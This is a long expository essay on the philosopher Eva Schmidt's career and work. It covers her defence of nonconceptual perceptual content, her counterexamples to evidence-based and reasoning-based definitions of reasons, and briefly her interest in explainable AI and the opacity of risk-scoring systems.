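# Eva Schmidt's career, from the philosophy of perception and reasons to explainable AI

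## Education, academic posts and the questions behind her work

Eva Schmidt is Professor of Theoretical Philosophy at TU Dortmund in western Germany. She works on epistemology (the theory of knowledge and justified belief), the philosophy of action and the philosophy of mind. Since 2017 she has also published on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), a field whose researchers try to make AI systems and their outputs understandable to the people who need to understand them. Before that, she specialized in how perception represents the world and what it is to have a reason for believing or doing something. In a published interview, *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (Schmidt and Steffen 2025), she gives one motive for the move. She already worked on explanations of human action, and she wondered whether explanations of that kind would also fit the outputs of an AI system. The answer affects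 how much engineers can borrow from the philosophy of action and how closely her work on XAI continues her earlier work.

### Saarland, Missouri and a thesis on perception

Schmidt spent most of her training and early career at Saarland University, in south-west Germany. She studied there from 1999 to 2005, taking a degree programme called *Historisch orientierte Kulturwissenschaften*, which TU Dortmund's *Eva Schmidt* translates as "Cultural Studies in Historical Perspective". Her subjects were mainly philosophy and history, which she also studied at the University of Missouri-Columbia in the academic year 2002/03 on a scholarship from the DAAD, the German Academic Exchange Service. She was a research associate at Saarland from 2006 to 2017 and received her doctorate in 2011. According to the CV in TU Dortmund's *Prof. Dr. Eva Schmidt*, her dissertation was titled "Experience Without Concepts: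 Nonconceptual Content and the Problem of Phenomenal Difference".

*Content*, in that title, means the way a mental state represents the world as being. For instance, a straw standing in a glass of water looks bent. Someone looking at it has a visual experience with the content that the straw is bent, and the experience is inaccurate because the straw is straight. A small child who trusts how the straw looks will also believe that it is bent, so a belief and an experience can apparently have the same content. But seeing the straw, with its colour and the kink at the water line, is quite unlike merely thinking about a bent straw in the next room. Philosophers use "phenomenal" for what a mental state is like for the person who has it. The second half of Schmidt's title points to a puzzle of this sort about why perceiving and thinking feel so different if both represent the world.

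One common answer appeals to concepts. Possessing a concept here means having abilities such as recognising instances again and drawing inferences about them. Suppose two friends walking in the woods both look at a chanterelle. One has the concept *chanterelle*, so she can recognise the next one and infer that she can fry this one for supper. Her companion lacks the concept and can do neither, but he still sees the mushroom clearly. Conceptualists hold that perceptual experience always involves the perceiver's concepts, so they would say that his experience involves simpler concepts, perhaps *yellow* and *funnel-shaped*. Nonconceptualists hold that a perceiver can represent something in experience without exercising the concepts needed to describe it, so his experience would not depend even on those simpler concepts. Schmidt defended nonconceptualism in the thesis and again in her book *Modest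 Nonconceptualism* (2015).

After her doctorate, Schmidt stayed at Saarland and also taught at the University of Luxembourg from 2012 to 2017 as a *chargée de cours associée*, an adjunct lecturer. In 2016/17 she was also acting professor for the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of culture at Saarland. German universities appoint acting professors when a chair is vacant or its holder is away. An acting professor does the chair holder's teaching and examining for a semester or two and has no claim to the chair afterwards.

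Her publications from the end of this period overlap in subject. In 2017, as she was turning to reasons in earnest, she published an article on the nature of reasons in *Ethics*, one of the main journals in moral philosophy. That same year, before she became a professor, she published her first AI paper, a short piece on trustworthy computer systems with Kevin Baum and Maximilian Köhl. She also kept writing about perception, with a book chapter on perceptual knowledge in 2018 and a German handbook entry on perception in 2019.

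### Zurich and the understanding of other people's reasons

Schmidt left Saarland in 2017 for a research post at the University of Zurich, which she held until 2019. According to her CV, she worked there "most recently" in a project called "The Structure and Development of Understanding Actions and Reasons", which fits with its grants beginning only in 2018. A distinction that runs through nearly all her later work helps explain what she and her colleagues wanted to find out.

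A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke. That the joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and that it will embarrass someone in the room is a reason to keep quiet. What the person ought to do depends on which reason outweighs the other. These reasons don't depend on what the person actually does, so someone who tells the joke without considering the embarrassment still had a reason not to tell it.

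A *motivating reason* is a consideration for which someone acted or formed a belief, whether or not it was a good one. The encyclopedia entry uses the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce obesity in children counts in favour of it, and if she introduces it for that reason, the same consideration also motivates her. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. She does what the good reasons support, but for a bad reason.

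Philosophers also disagree about what sort of thing a reason is. Most hold that normative reasons, the ones that count in favour of an action, must be facts. Motivating reasons, the ones for which people act, are harder to classify because people often act on false beliefs. This may suggest that motivating reasons are mental states, such as beliefs and desires, rather than facts. The Zurich part of the project, under the philosopher Hans-Johann Glock, started from the opposite hypothesis, that reasons for action are objective facts, and had to show how this view could explain what people do when they are mistaken.

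The FWF, Austria's science fund, illustrates the difficulty with a boy called Max, who wants chocolate and knows that there is some in the drawer. The fact that the chocolate is there gives him an objective reason to go to the drawer. If someone takes the chocolate away without his knowing, he loses that objective reason but goes to the drawer anyway, and his behaviour still makes sense. In the project's terms, his belief still gives him a *subjective* reason, a fact as he conceives it. The German funder DFG's entry for the project, *The structure and development of understanding actions and reasons*, is slightly more exact. It describes a belief as a perspective on the objective situation and a false belief as representing a potential fact. If that is right, we can explain Max's behaviour by talking about the chocolate and the drawer as he sees them, without switching to his mental states.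 A critic will answer that once the chocolate has gone, only Max's believing that it is there can move him. Schmidt took up the dispute in two papers with Glock.

Glock's strand was one of three. The other two combined philosophy with developmental psychology to study how children come to understand what other people do. Tobias Schlicht of Ruhr University Bochum, the project's speaker, worked with the Salzburg psychologist Josef Perner on a sequence of stages. They proposed that infants between six and twelve months expect people to do what they usually do and have no sense of reasons. At about eighteen months, children begin to expect people to do what they *should* do to bring about something worth having. They don't grasp until around four that someone may act on a mistaken view, as Max does. In the third strand, Perner and Albert Newen, also at Bochum, studied how the mind stores information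 on people and objects in something like files. They hoped to explain the old puzzle of why infants of seven to fifteen months seem to pass implicit tests of false-belief understanding, while children fail explicit ones until they are about four.

The rival was the dominant "theory of mind" approach, which explains behaviour by combining what a person wants with what she thinks will get it, regardless of whether the goal is worthwhile. Perner's side called its alternative *teleology*, explanation by goals, and held that a goal gives someone a reason to pursue it only if it is worth pursuing. Tests of the two approaches' differing predictions gave mixed results. In one experiment, infants watched two balls end up in different places, one moving as if on purpose and the other just rolling. If children start to see goals as worthwhile at around eighteen months, the older infants should take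 more interest in where the purposeful ball had gone. The researchers reported that this test "proved unsatisfactory" and was still being developed when the Austrian grant ended, though they thought they had discredited interpretations of earlier findings that placed the ability at a younger age.

The researchers had more success with the four-year-olds. Young children are confused when told that Susie's mother is the teacher, because they cannot yet hold two perspectives on one person together. The researchers confirmed that this difficulty correlates with the failure to understand false beliefs, and showed that the wording of the identity statement does not cause it. This is reasonably good evidence that children come to understand perspectives at around four. The contrast with theory of mind depends equally on the claim about eighteen-month-olds, which still had no working test.

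Three national funds paid for the work under a scheme for joint German, Austrian and Swiss research. The German Research Foundation (DFG) lists its part as running from 2018 to 2024. The FWF gave Perner's group in Salzburg €387,615 for the period from June 2018 to November 2022. Glock held the Swiss National Science Foundation's grant at Zurich from 2018 to 2021, according to Philosophie.ch's *Woran forschen PhilosophInnen in der Schweiz in 2019?* Schmidt left well before any of these grants ended, but she kept up the connection. "Teleology first", a 2021 commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, has ten authors, including Schmidt and all four project leaders. It responds to a paper about whether people grasp knowledge before belief, and puts goals before both.

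The project's researchers studied only how one person makes sense of another's actions, from the outside and often with incomplete information. They set aside how people perform actions and how they understand their own. This restriction is relevant to Schmidt's later work on AI because a person who receives a recommendation from a computer is in a similar position, although it is far from obvious whether the computer has reasons.

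### Dortmund and the problem of opaque machines

In 2019 Schmidt became junior professor of theoretical philosophy at TU Dortmund. Germany introduced the junior professorship in 2002 so that academics could qualify for a chair without first writing a *Habilitation*, the traditional second thesis. A standard junior professorship is temporary, and its holder must then compete for a chair, usually at another university. Schmidt's post was tenure-track, which at TU Dortmund means that the holder can obtain a permanent professorship through a shortened appointment procedure after a fixed probation period. The university had announced in 2018 that it would create sixteen such posts. Schmidt's probation lasted until the end of 2024, and she became a full professor on 1 January 2025.

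Her essays for general readers give some idea of what she was thinking about around the time of the move. Philosophie.ch's *Eva Schmidt* lists one from May 2019 on using reasons to understand other people's actions, one from June 2020 on explainable AI, and one from September 2020 on whether we may believe what we want.

The middle essay is about what researchers call *opacity*, which means that an AI system's workings do not show people why it gave a particular output. In the interview with Steffen, Schmidt gives the example of a judge deciding between a harsh and a mild sentence. An AI system gives the convicted man a high risk score, which suggests that he is likely to offend again, and the judge is inclined to lengthen the sentence. But Schmidt points out that some of these systems have given harsher scores to people of colour than to white people. A judge who sees only the score cannot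 tell whether it reflects the man's record or his race.

If the warning had come from a probation officer, the judge could have asked her why she thought so. He could then have considered whether she really formed her view on those grounds, which is a question about motivating reasons, and whether the grounds were any good, which is a question about normative reasons. With an opaque system, he can't settle either question. In an abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, Schmidt says explainable AI is meant to overcome opacity by making such systems "understandable to suitable stakeholders".

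Schmidt and Steffen include a definition on which a system is explainable only in a certain respect and in a certain context. A relevant person in that context must have access to information that can improve her understanding and thereby serve her practical interests or some wider social aim. An explanation of a program's diagnosis may help a doctor but be useless to the patient, who knows less medicine. How much each of them knows about computing matters too. The definition leaves open what form the information takes. It might be a list of the factors that raised a score, or something closer to the explanation a probation officer would give. Schmidt's background in the theory of reasons bears most directly on that choice.

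Her current posts and grants cover all of these interests. She belongs to Explainable Intelligent Systems, a research project shared by TU Dortmund and Saarland University, where she trained. She is also a principal investigator at the Lamarr Institute, a centre for machine learning and AI. She leads a DFG project on epistemic dilemmas, cases in which a person seems bound to break some rule of good thinking whatever she believes. With Ori Beck and Assaf Weksler, two philosophers in Israel, she runs another project, "Naive Realism under Pressure", on the view that when we see an object, we are in direct contact with the object itself. This project belongs to the philosophy of perception, the field in which she wrote her doctorate.

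## Her defence of perception without concepts

### Why some philosophers think seeing needs concepts

Someone who sees a wet pavement has a good reason to believe that it is wet. Both sides in the dispute that Schmidt joined with her thesis accept this. The conceptualists John McDowell and Bill Brewer think the experience can provide this reason only if it already involves concepts. Byrne, in *Perception and conceptual content* (2013), quotes McDowell's claim that experiences can stand in rational relations to beliefs "only if we take it that experiences have conceptual content".

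The worry behind this claim comes from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who attacked what he called the "myth of the given". A bare sensation might cause a belief, as a bump on the head might, without being a *reason* for it. McDowell and Brewer conclude that an experience must already represent the world in the way beliefs do. Settegast (2023), a recent defender of McDowell, describes an attraction of this view. If we can see the very thing we judge to be so, we can justify the judgement by pointing to what we see, without inferring it from anything else.

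Nonconceptualists such as Gareth Evans and Christopher Peacocke reject the conclusion. Evans brought the notion of nonconceptual content into analytic philosophy in 1982, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content*. He doubted that we have a concept for every shade of colour we can tell apart. Others pointed out that babies and animals seem to see perfectly well, and that people apparently learn many of their concepts from what they see. But nonconceptualists still have to explain how an experience without concepts can justify a belief.

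Schmidt tried to do so in *Modest Nonconceptualism*, published in July 2015. That October she summarised parts of it in a series of posts on a philosophy of mind blog, where other philosophers could question her.

### Having a concept and using it

Nonconceptualists usually define their view in terms of the concepts a perceiver *has*. In the blog post *Concept Possession Isn't Good Enough*, Schmidt gives the example of her infant daughter, who crawls towards a blue ball and grasps it. The child apparently sees the ball but is probably too young to have the concepts *blue* and *ball*. On the usual definition, this makes her experience nonconceptual.

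Schmidt thinks this definition is too weak. She compares it to a rule that anyone opening a German bank account must have an address. Knowing this rule doesn't help us find out what a bank account is, or what is in one. Similarly, even if only creatures with concepts can have experiences, we would still not know whether concepts play any part in the experiences themselves. She therefore asks which concepts the perceiver has to *exercise*. On her version of the *state view*, a perceiver never has to exercise all the concepts needed to specify what she experiences. An adult who has the concept *ball* can see a ball without exercising that concept.

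The *content view* concerns the content itself. Philosophers in this debate usually take the content of a belief to consist of ways of thinking of things, which Gottlob Frege called senses or *modes of presentation*. Schmidt illustrates why with Mary Jane, who does not know that Peter Parker is Spiderman. She believes that her neighbour is Peter Parker and that Spiderman is a superhero. We have to distinguish her two ways of thinking of him, because if we described her beliefs only by the man they are about, we would wrongly say that they justify her in believing that her neighbour is a superhero. According to *Introducing Modest Nonconceptualism*, Schmidt holds that the content of an experience never consists entirely of such senses.

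Other philosophers had pointed out that the state view doesn't obviously imply the content view. Even if the baby sees the ball without concepts, her experience might have the same kind of content as an adult's belief. Schmidt connects the two views with a *state-to-content principle*, which says that a state is conceptual if and only if its content consists of concepts. Her argument for it, in *Yes, We Can*, starts from what philosophers want the notion of content to explain: how perception justifies beliefs, how thoughts can be about the world at all, and what experience is like for the perceiver.

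Suppose Dagmar believes that this cat is orange and that cats are animals, and infers that some animals are orange. Whether the inference justifies her conclusion depends on which concepts she uses and how she combines them, so we should describe the content of her beliefs in a way that reflects both. If she can see the cat without using those concepts, we don't have that reason to give her experience the same kind of content. We should then describe her experience according to how things look to her.

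The argument assumes that we should ascribe to a state only the content that serves these purposes. A critic who thinks that experiences have their contents regardless of what philosophers want to explain could accept the state view and still reject the content view. Schmidt rejected another argument for the principle, from Richard Heck. Heck had argued that experience can't have conceptual content because it lacks the flexibility of thought, in which anyone who can think that a cat is orange can also think that it is black. Schmidt replied that perception has much the same flexibility, since anyone who can see an orange cat can also see cats of other colours.

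### How the space around a perceiver is filled

For the content of experience, Schmidt adopts Peacocke's idea of *scenario content*, which specifies how the space around the perceiver is filled. For someone sitting at a kitchen table, it might include a flat brown surface just in front of her and a curved white one, the side of a mug, an arm's length to the right. The experience is accurate if the space around her is filled in that way. Its content is more like a scale model of the kitchen than a sentence about it, so it is accurate or inaccurate rather than true or false.

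Schmidt chose scenario content partly because it captures the experience of being in the middle of the world one perceives. She also thinks it respects the limits of what perception can justify. If a jar is hidden behind a mug, the perceiver has no visual justification for beliefs about the jar, and we should not include it in what she sees.

In a 2016 review of the book, the philosopher Jacob Berger thought that Schmidt had asserted more than argued that scenario content was the best candidate. He also criticised her argument that we seem to see objects and their properties directly, without noticing any modes of presentation, and that scenario content explains this because it contains none. Berger replied that conceptualists can say we perceive mugs and tables *by means of* modes of presentation without perceiving the modes themselves. This seems right, since a reader can see a page through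 her glasses without seeing the glasses.

Berger also criticised Schmidt for not explaining what gives an experience its content, for example what makes a perceiver's state represent a white surface on the right rather than something else. He suspected that Schmidt was relying on a theory that explains content by what normally causes a state, and he preferred one that explains it by how perceptual states relate to each other. Schmidt does leave this unexplained, but conceptualists have to explain it too, so the objection doesn't favour their view.

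### Babies, animals and the modest part of the view

Schmidt accepts the *Autonomy Thesis*, that a creature could have perceptual experiences without having any concepts. On her account, the creature's perceptual systems must represent things around it, and these representations must be available to the system that guides its behaviour. Both conditions concern how the creature's brain works, and it need not understand anything about them.

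She had argued for part of this in her 2010 article "The Argument from Animal and Infant Perception". According to the argument, some animals and infants have perceptual experiences but no concepts, so their experiences must have nonconceptual content. Adults' experiences have the same kind of content, so it must be nonconceptual too. McDowell had rejected the first step, holding that animals and infants are sensitive to their surroundings but don't have experiences with genuine content, a view Schmidt attacked. A conceptualist might instead accept that infants have such experiences but deny that adults' experiences are of the same kind, perhaps because learning concepts changes how people see.

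McDowell also thought that an experience has content only if it presents the world as objective, meaning that things are there whether or not anyone perceives them, and that presenting the world this way requires concepts. In the article *Does perceptual content have to be objective?* (2015), Schmidt replied that the perceiver's own conception of objectivity can't be what makes perception objective, and that we don't need to appeal to any other ability of the perceiver either. In the book she settles for a weaker requirement, that the world is perceptually presented to the subject, and explains this by how the perceptual systems work. A defender of McDowell will probably reply that this is only the sensitivity McDowell was already willing to grant to animals.

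Schmidt calls her nonconceptualism modest partly because she allows that concepts sometimes shape what we see. For example, a gardener may see a yarrow plant in a way that depends on her having the concept *yarrow*. Schmidt can accept this, since she claims only that some of what we experience is nonconceptual. She is also modest about what nonconceptual content can explain, as she does not use scenario content alone to explain how beliefs are justified.

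### The teal dress in the dark

Evans's remark about colours grew into the most discussed argument for nonconceptualism, the argument from *fineness of grain*. We can tell apart far more shades than we have general colour concepts for. McDowell answered that we can always use a demonstrative concept, the kind a person expresses when she points at a dress and says "that shade". On his view, someone who has never heard of teal can still have a concept for the colour of a teal dress while looking at it.

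In *Arguments from Phenomenology*, a chapter of the book, Schmidt concedes that this reply works at first. She even accepts Brewer's more precise version, in which the concept picks out the dress's colour rather than its shape because the perceiver attends to the colour and keeps track of it. If the dress is really yellow and only looks teal to her, the conceptualist can say the concept refers to the shade it would track under normal conditions.

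She thinks the reply fails when there is nothing to point at. In *Conceptualism Can’t Account for the Phenomenology of Hallucination*, she compares seeing a teal dress with hallucinating one in a pitch-black room. A conceptualist can say that the real dress's colour gives the experience its particular feel, but nothing in the dark room is teal. Appealing to the teal that the concept would normally track doesn't help, because that teal would be a property that nothing in the room has, and a property isn't a concept. If it accounts for how the hallucination feels, the conceptualist has let in nonconceptual content.

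The conceptualist might say instead that the mode of presentation produces the feel, since it is the same in both cases. Schmidt objects that this conflicts with the *transparency* of experience. When she concentrates on what it is like to see the dress, she finds only the dress and its colour, and no feature of her experience that makes it feel teal.

Cunningham, reviewing the book in *Eva Schmidt's Modest Nonconceptualism*, replies much as Berger did that modes of presentation may themselves be transparent, so that we are aware only of what they present. This is a good reply when there is a dress, but it is less convincing in the dark room, where there is no teal for a transparent mode of presentation to present.

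A conceptualist could also deny that the two experiences feel the same. On one version of *disjunctivism*, seeing a dress and hallucinating one are different kinds of experience and feel different, but the person hallucinating can't tell that hers is different. Schmidt replies that this is incompatible with conceptualism, because conceptualists hold that the two experiences have the same content. She adds that Brewer gave up the idea of perceptual content in 2006.

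Cunningham sees no incoherence in holding both views, and thinks that McDowell and the earlier Brewer plausibly did. Some philosophers ascribe content to experience to explain what seeing and hallucinating have in common, but conceptualists do so to explain how experience can justify beliefs. Cunningham seems to be right about this, which narrows Schmidt's argument considerably. She has a good case against conceptualists who think that a hallucination can share both its content and its feel with seeing, but other conceptualists can accept her description of the dark room without giving up their view.

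Other conceptualists don't rely on demonstrative concepts. Berger complained that Schmidt had overlooked Pete Mandik, who appeals to comparative concepts such as *darker than the shade on the right*. With these, Mandik can explain why we can tell two very similar shades apart side by side but not one after the other. Rocco Gennaro, another conceptualist, made a similar suggestion under Schmidt's post on hallucination. She asked him which concept we use when we see one of the shades by itself. It can't be a comparative concept, because we have nothing to compare the shade with, and yet the experience surely has something in common with seeing the same shade in the pair.

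Gennaro replied that the two experiences might differ slightly. The perceiver might see the shade as a kind of dark red when it is alone and as a more specific red when it is next to another shade. Schmidt worried that this gave the perceiver more than one concept for a shade that looks only one way to her, but Gennaro saw no reason why several concepts couldn't combine in one experience.

She then asked why the same concepts should produce a vivid experience in a hallucination but not in a mistaken belief. Gennaro answered that beliefs lack the sensory component that perceptions and hallucinations have. But if the sensory component makes the difference, concepts alone don't explain how the hallucination feels. Gennaro can accept this as long as the sensory component doesn't represent anything without concepts, and Schmidt would want to know why it doesn't.

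### Illusions that seem to contradict themselves

Schmidt also draws on a puzzle from Crane's *The Waterfall Illusion* (1988). Someone who stares at a waterfall and then looks at the rocks beside it will seem to see them drift upwards, yet they also seem to stay where they are. If so, a single experience represents the rocks as both moving and not moving. A person could hardly judge that in one thought, because anyone who understands the concept *moving* won't apply it to a rock and withhold it from that rock at the same time. Crane concluded that the content of the experience does not consist of concepts. Schmidt develops his argument to support her more limited claim that at least some of what we experience doesn't require us to exercise the matching concepts.

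Conceptualists have questioned whether the illusion is contradictory. An early reply was that we have two conflicting experiences at once, produced by two different mechanisms for detecting motion. Serrano (2020) later gave another conceptualist answer on which the content isn't contradictory. The argument therefore depends on Crane's description of the illusion being correct, and it is hard to tell by introspection whether we are having one contradictory experience or two conflicting ones.

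Schmidt also takes an argument from Sean Kelly about how a colour looks on different materials. The same shade of purple looks different on a steel ball and on a wool carpet, and she doubts that purely conceptual content can capture the difference. Cunningham notes that Schmidt does not say this argument supports her limited claim about exercising concepts, and some nonconceptualists think that conceptualists can explain such cases.

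### How an experience can justify a belief

These arguments would be of little use if McDowell and Brewer were right that only conceptual experiences can justify beliefs. Schmidt answers that, besides its scenario content, an experience has what she calls *external* content. By this she means the state of affairs that the experience is about. Suppose a woman sees a computer screen in front of her and comes to believe that there is one. Her experience presents a filled region of space and her belief involves the concept *screen*, but both represent the same state of affairs, so if the experience is accurate, the belief is true.

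Schmidt adds two conditions about how the woman gets from the experience to the belief. First, since she has the concept *screen*, she finds it "primitively compelling", in Peacocke's phrase, to form the belief when she has the experience, without working it out from other beliefs. Second, she must form it in response to the particular state of affairs that her experience represents.

In the chapter *The Epistemological Objection*, Schmidt (2015) uses this account against McDowell and Brewer. They hold that justification is always a kind of inference, which would require both the experience and the belief to have conceptual content. She replies that a step from an accurate experience to a true belief can justify the belief even though only the belief has conceptual content. McDowell and Brewer also hold that a person's reasons must be accessible to that person. Schmidt argues that nonconceptual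 experiences and their contents can be the perceiver's own reasons because they belong to her mental life.

Cunningham was not sure whether the woman's reason, on this account, is what her experience represents or the fact that she is having the experience. Schmidt claims that both states and their contents can be reasons, but this does not settle which is the woman's reason here.

Cunningham also asks what it means to find a belief primitively compelling. If it means having a further belief, that one ought to believe what one sees, then the perceptual belief rests on another belief and the experience alone has not justified it. If it is some other state of mind, conceptualists can complain that Schmidt has invented it to solve the problem. If it is only a process in the brain, Schmidt's account looks much like *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process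 that usually produces true beliefs. That would be awkward for Schmidt, who wants to respect the conceptualists' demand that people have reasons of their own for what they believe.

Schmidt's best reply is probably the condition that the woman must *respond* to what her experience represents, since a reliabilist doesn't require this. But Schmidt would have to explain what responding is, and Cunningham could then ask whether it is a state of mind or a brain process. What makes something a person's own reason remained an important question in Schmidt's later work on reasons.

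### Perception in her current work

Schmidt continued to write about the dispute in her entry "Conceptualism and Nonconceptualism About Perceptual Experience", which appeared in 2025 in the third edition of the *Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*. She introduces the state view and the content view, then presents three arguments for nonconceptualism, based on fineness of grain, perception in animals and infants, and how people acquire concepts. She then presents four arguments for conceptualism, all about knowledge and justification.

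She has also returned to naive realism, the idea that perception puts us in direct contact with objects. Berger had noted that she had given this idea little space in her book and had assumed that experiences represent the world. Since 2023, the German Research Foundation (DFG) has funded her project on it with Beck and Weksler, "Naive Realism under Pressure". According to the DFG's *Der naive Realismus unter Druck*, the researchers begin with a strict version, on which experiences have no representational content and the things we perceive completely determine what our experiences are like.

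They examine three difficulties for it. First, a perceptual system can respond in different ways to the same object, which changes what the experience is like. Second, perceiving involves reusable abilities to pick things out, which seems to mean that perception has content after all. The third difficulty resembles the one Schmidt faced in 2015. If seeing a screen is only a relation to the screen, it is unclear how it can justify the belief that a screen is there, because beliefs seem to need support from something with content.

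The three philosophers are looking for ways naive realists could answer these challenges or adapt their view. Later, they plan to ask whether naive realists could accept that experiences have some content without becoming representationalists, their main rivals. Schmidt defended a representationalist view in the book, and helping to find the best replies for naive realists does not mean she has abandoned it. PhilEvents' announcement *Naïve Realism 2.0* lists her talk "Against Fine-Grained Perceptual Reasons" in the programme of a project workshop in Dortmund in February 2026.

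## Her work on reasons for belief and action

Schmidt's account of perception left open what makes a consideration a person's own reason. In articles published from 2017 on, she also took up the more basic question of what it is for something to be a reason. Some philosophers think we can say little more than that a normative reason counts in favour of an action or a belief. Others have tried to define reasons in terms of something else. Schmidt has argued against two of these definitions, each time using an example of someone who drank too much the night before.

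### Reasons as evidence

Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star hold that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if it is evidence that she ought to do it. Logins (2022) explains the attractions of this view in *The Evidence View*. If a man is in terrible pain because his foot is stuck under the wheel of a car, his pain is both a reason for his friend to help him and evidence that the friend ought to help. Evidence comes in degrees, so the view readily explains why some reasons are weightier than others. It covers belief as well as action.

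Critics had already objected that some evidence is not a reason. If a reliable newspaper reports a famine, the report is evidence that readers ought to give to charity, but their reason to give seems to be that people are starving, not that a newspaper says so. Kearns and Star replied that the report is a reason too. In their view, we doubt this only because newspapers can be wrong, but hardly any reason is conclusive.

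That reply doesn't help with the student case in Schmidt's 2017 article in *Ethics*. Henry ought to do his best in a biology exam, which requires him to study all Sunday. On Saturday night he gets so drunk that he wakes up remembering nothing about the exam. He finds a note from his father telling him to study for it, and correctly concludes that he ought to study. The best explanation he can find is that he ought to do his best in the exam, so he concludes that as well. The fact that he ought to study is therefore evidence that he ought to do his best, and Kearns and Star have to call it a reason to do his best. Schmidt thinks this is the wrong way round. Henry ought to study because he ought to do his best, and the fact that he ought to study gives him no reason to do his best.

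According to her diagnosis, evidence can run in both directions between an end and its means, whereas reasons run only from the end to the means. Similarly, smoke and fire are each evidence of the other, but only the fire produces the smoke. Kearns and Star could insist that Henry's conclusion about studying helps him work out what to do, which is what they think reasons are for. But then a student wondering whether an exam was worth the effort could count the duty to study for it as a point in the exam's favour, which seems absurd. Logins accepts the counterexample.

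Schneider (2026) raises another new objection to the definition in *Reasons as Evidence and the Asymmetry Charge*, which concentrates on belief and doesn't use Schmidt's case. He imagines Anna, who has strong evidence that there is no cat in her drawer, although there is one. Schneider argues that evidence about what she *ought* to believe can mislead her in the same way, but that reasons can't, because if her reasons decisively favour a belief, she ought to hold it.

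A defender of the definition might say that what Anna ought to believe depends only on the information she has. But then the question of what she ought to believe changes whenever she learns something, so she can't gather more evidence about the same question. The defender might instead say that Anna ought to believe only what is true, but Schneider thinks ordinary evidence, such as a reliable adviser's word, would then no longer be a reason to believe anything. His argument relies on disputed claims about the meaning of "ought". Schmidt's relies mainly on our judgement about Henry, which is easier to accept.

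### Reasons as premises of good reasoning

Logins thinks that the evidence view, once fully developed, becomes a version of the *reasoning view*, on which normative reasons are premises of good reasoning. For example, a woman who intends to help starving people can decide to donate to Oxfam by reasoning from the facts that they are starving and that a donation would help them. Those facts are therefore reasons for her to donate. She doesn't have to go through this reasoning, as long as it is available to her.

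In *Where Reasons and Reasoning Come Apart*, published in the journal *Noûs*, Schmidt replied with the case of Peter, who gives his husband Bob ten red roses on every wedding anniversary. Neither of them otherwise cares about flowers. After a night of heavy drinking, Peter has forgotten what day it is, but he finds himself intending to go to the florist's and correctly infers that today must be their anniversary. Since he intends to give Bob roses every anniversary, he decides to give him roses today.

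Peter has reasoned well, and one of his premises was that he intends to go to the florist's. On the reasoning view, this makes his intention a reason to give Bob roses. Schmidt disagrees, because the only point of going to the florist's is to get the roses. She imagines that the only roses for sale come from badly paid workers in horrible conditions. Peter can weigh this against the fact that the roses would make Bob happy, but it would make no sense for him to also count his plan to go to the florist's in favor of giving Bob the roses.

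An obvious response is that Peter reasons twice, first about what day it is and then about what to do. His intention would then be a reason only to believe that it is their anniversary. Schmidt warns that dividing up reasoning can exclude genuine reasons. Suppose Bob has promised Peter a cake and they are out of flour. Bob's promise is a reason to buy flour, although he gets from the promise to buying flour only by deciding to bake. If a premise were a reason only for the next step, his promise would be a reason to bake but not to buy flour.

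Kietzmann (2023), in *Why reasons and reasoning don’t come apart*, tries to divide Peter's reasoning but not Bob's. He distinguishes a *train* of reasoning, which a person goes through at a particular time, from a *pattern*, which she follows as a cook follows a recipe. Peter may go through a single train, but he follows two patterns with different *constitutive aims*. A constitutive aim makes an activity the kind of activity it is. The aim of checkmate does this for chess, but the aim of winning prize money does not, since a player could lack it and still be playing chess. For Kietzmann, theoretical reasoning aims at true belief and practical reasoning at good action. A premise is a reason for a later conclusion only if all the steps between them are of the same kind. Bob's promise can then be a reason to buy flour because his steps are all practical, whereas Peter switches from theoretical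 to practical reasoning halfway.

Schmidt had anticipated an appeal to aims and argued that one piece of reasoning can have both a practical and a theoretical aim. She borrows an example from Michael Bratman about a combat pilot who wants to help win the war. The pilot concludes that she will bomb a munitions factory and that this will destroy the school nearby. She intends to hit the factory but only foresees the destruction of the school, so her reasoning leads to both an intention and a belief. Schmidt infers that the reasoning is both practical and theoretical.

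Kietzmann replies that when the pilot works out what else her bombs will destroy, she is trying to find out something true. She does this to decide well, but that is a further aim, like the prize money. This seems right, since she could be wrong about the school and still be right that bombing the factory will help the war effort. Kietzmann adds that separating the two kinds of reasoning explains the difference between what the pilot intends and what she foresees, which Schmidt also wants to preserve. Peter's reasoning is even easier to divide, at the point where he realises what day it is.

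The cake example is more of a problem for Kietzmann. Bob might go straight from his promise to deciding to bake, but he might first conclude that he *ought* to bake. This conclusion is a belief, and in forming it he seems to be aiming at the truth. If so, he switches from theoretical to practical reasoning just as Peter does, and his promise is no longer a reason to buy flour. Schmidt raises this difficulty for a related proposal, that we should treat as much of a person's reasoning as possible as theoretical. Kietzmann could answer that thinking about what one ought to do is already practical, but he would have to explain why, since it can end in a belief.

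In the second counterexample in Schmidt's article, Haya reads one reliable forecast that there will be a white Christmas and another that there won't, and she rightly *suspends judgment*, leaving the question open. Schmidt argues that neither forecast is a reason to suspend judgment, because each supports an answer. Kietzmann replies that when we call something a reason, we mean the whole set of premises, so the first forecast is a reason to suspend judgment only together with the second. But people often weigh reasons one at a time, as Peter does with the workers' conditions and Bob's happiness, and Kietzmann would have to explain how they can do this if a reason is always a whole set.

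Kietzmann concludes that defenders of the reasoning view must refine it by distinguishing practical from theoretical reasoning and treating premises as reasons only in combination. In reply to a separate objection from Logins, he adds that whether a fact is a reason can depend on how someone thinks of it. A man may have reason to kiss his wife when he runs into her, but not to kiss the Russell Professor of Natural Philosophy, even if his wife holds that chair. Schmidt's examples therefore succeed against the simple definition, though a more complicated one may withstand them.

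### Goals and rules as reasons for action

With Hans-Johann Glock, who led the Zurich project, Schmidt worked on what moves people to act. They think that people usually act for reasons in the world, not for mental states. In *Pluralism about practical reasons and reason explanations* (2021), they argue that these reasons are more varied than many philosophers who share this view suppose. Maria Alvarez, for instance, thinks they are all facts. Glock and Schmidt also allow possible facts, so what someone falsely believes, as Max does about the chocolate, can still be the reason for which they act.

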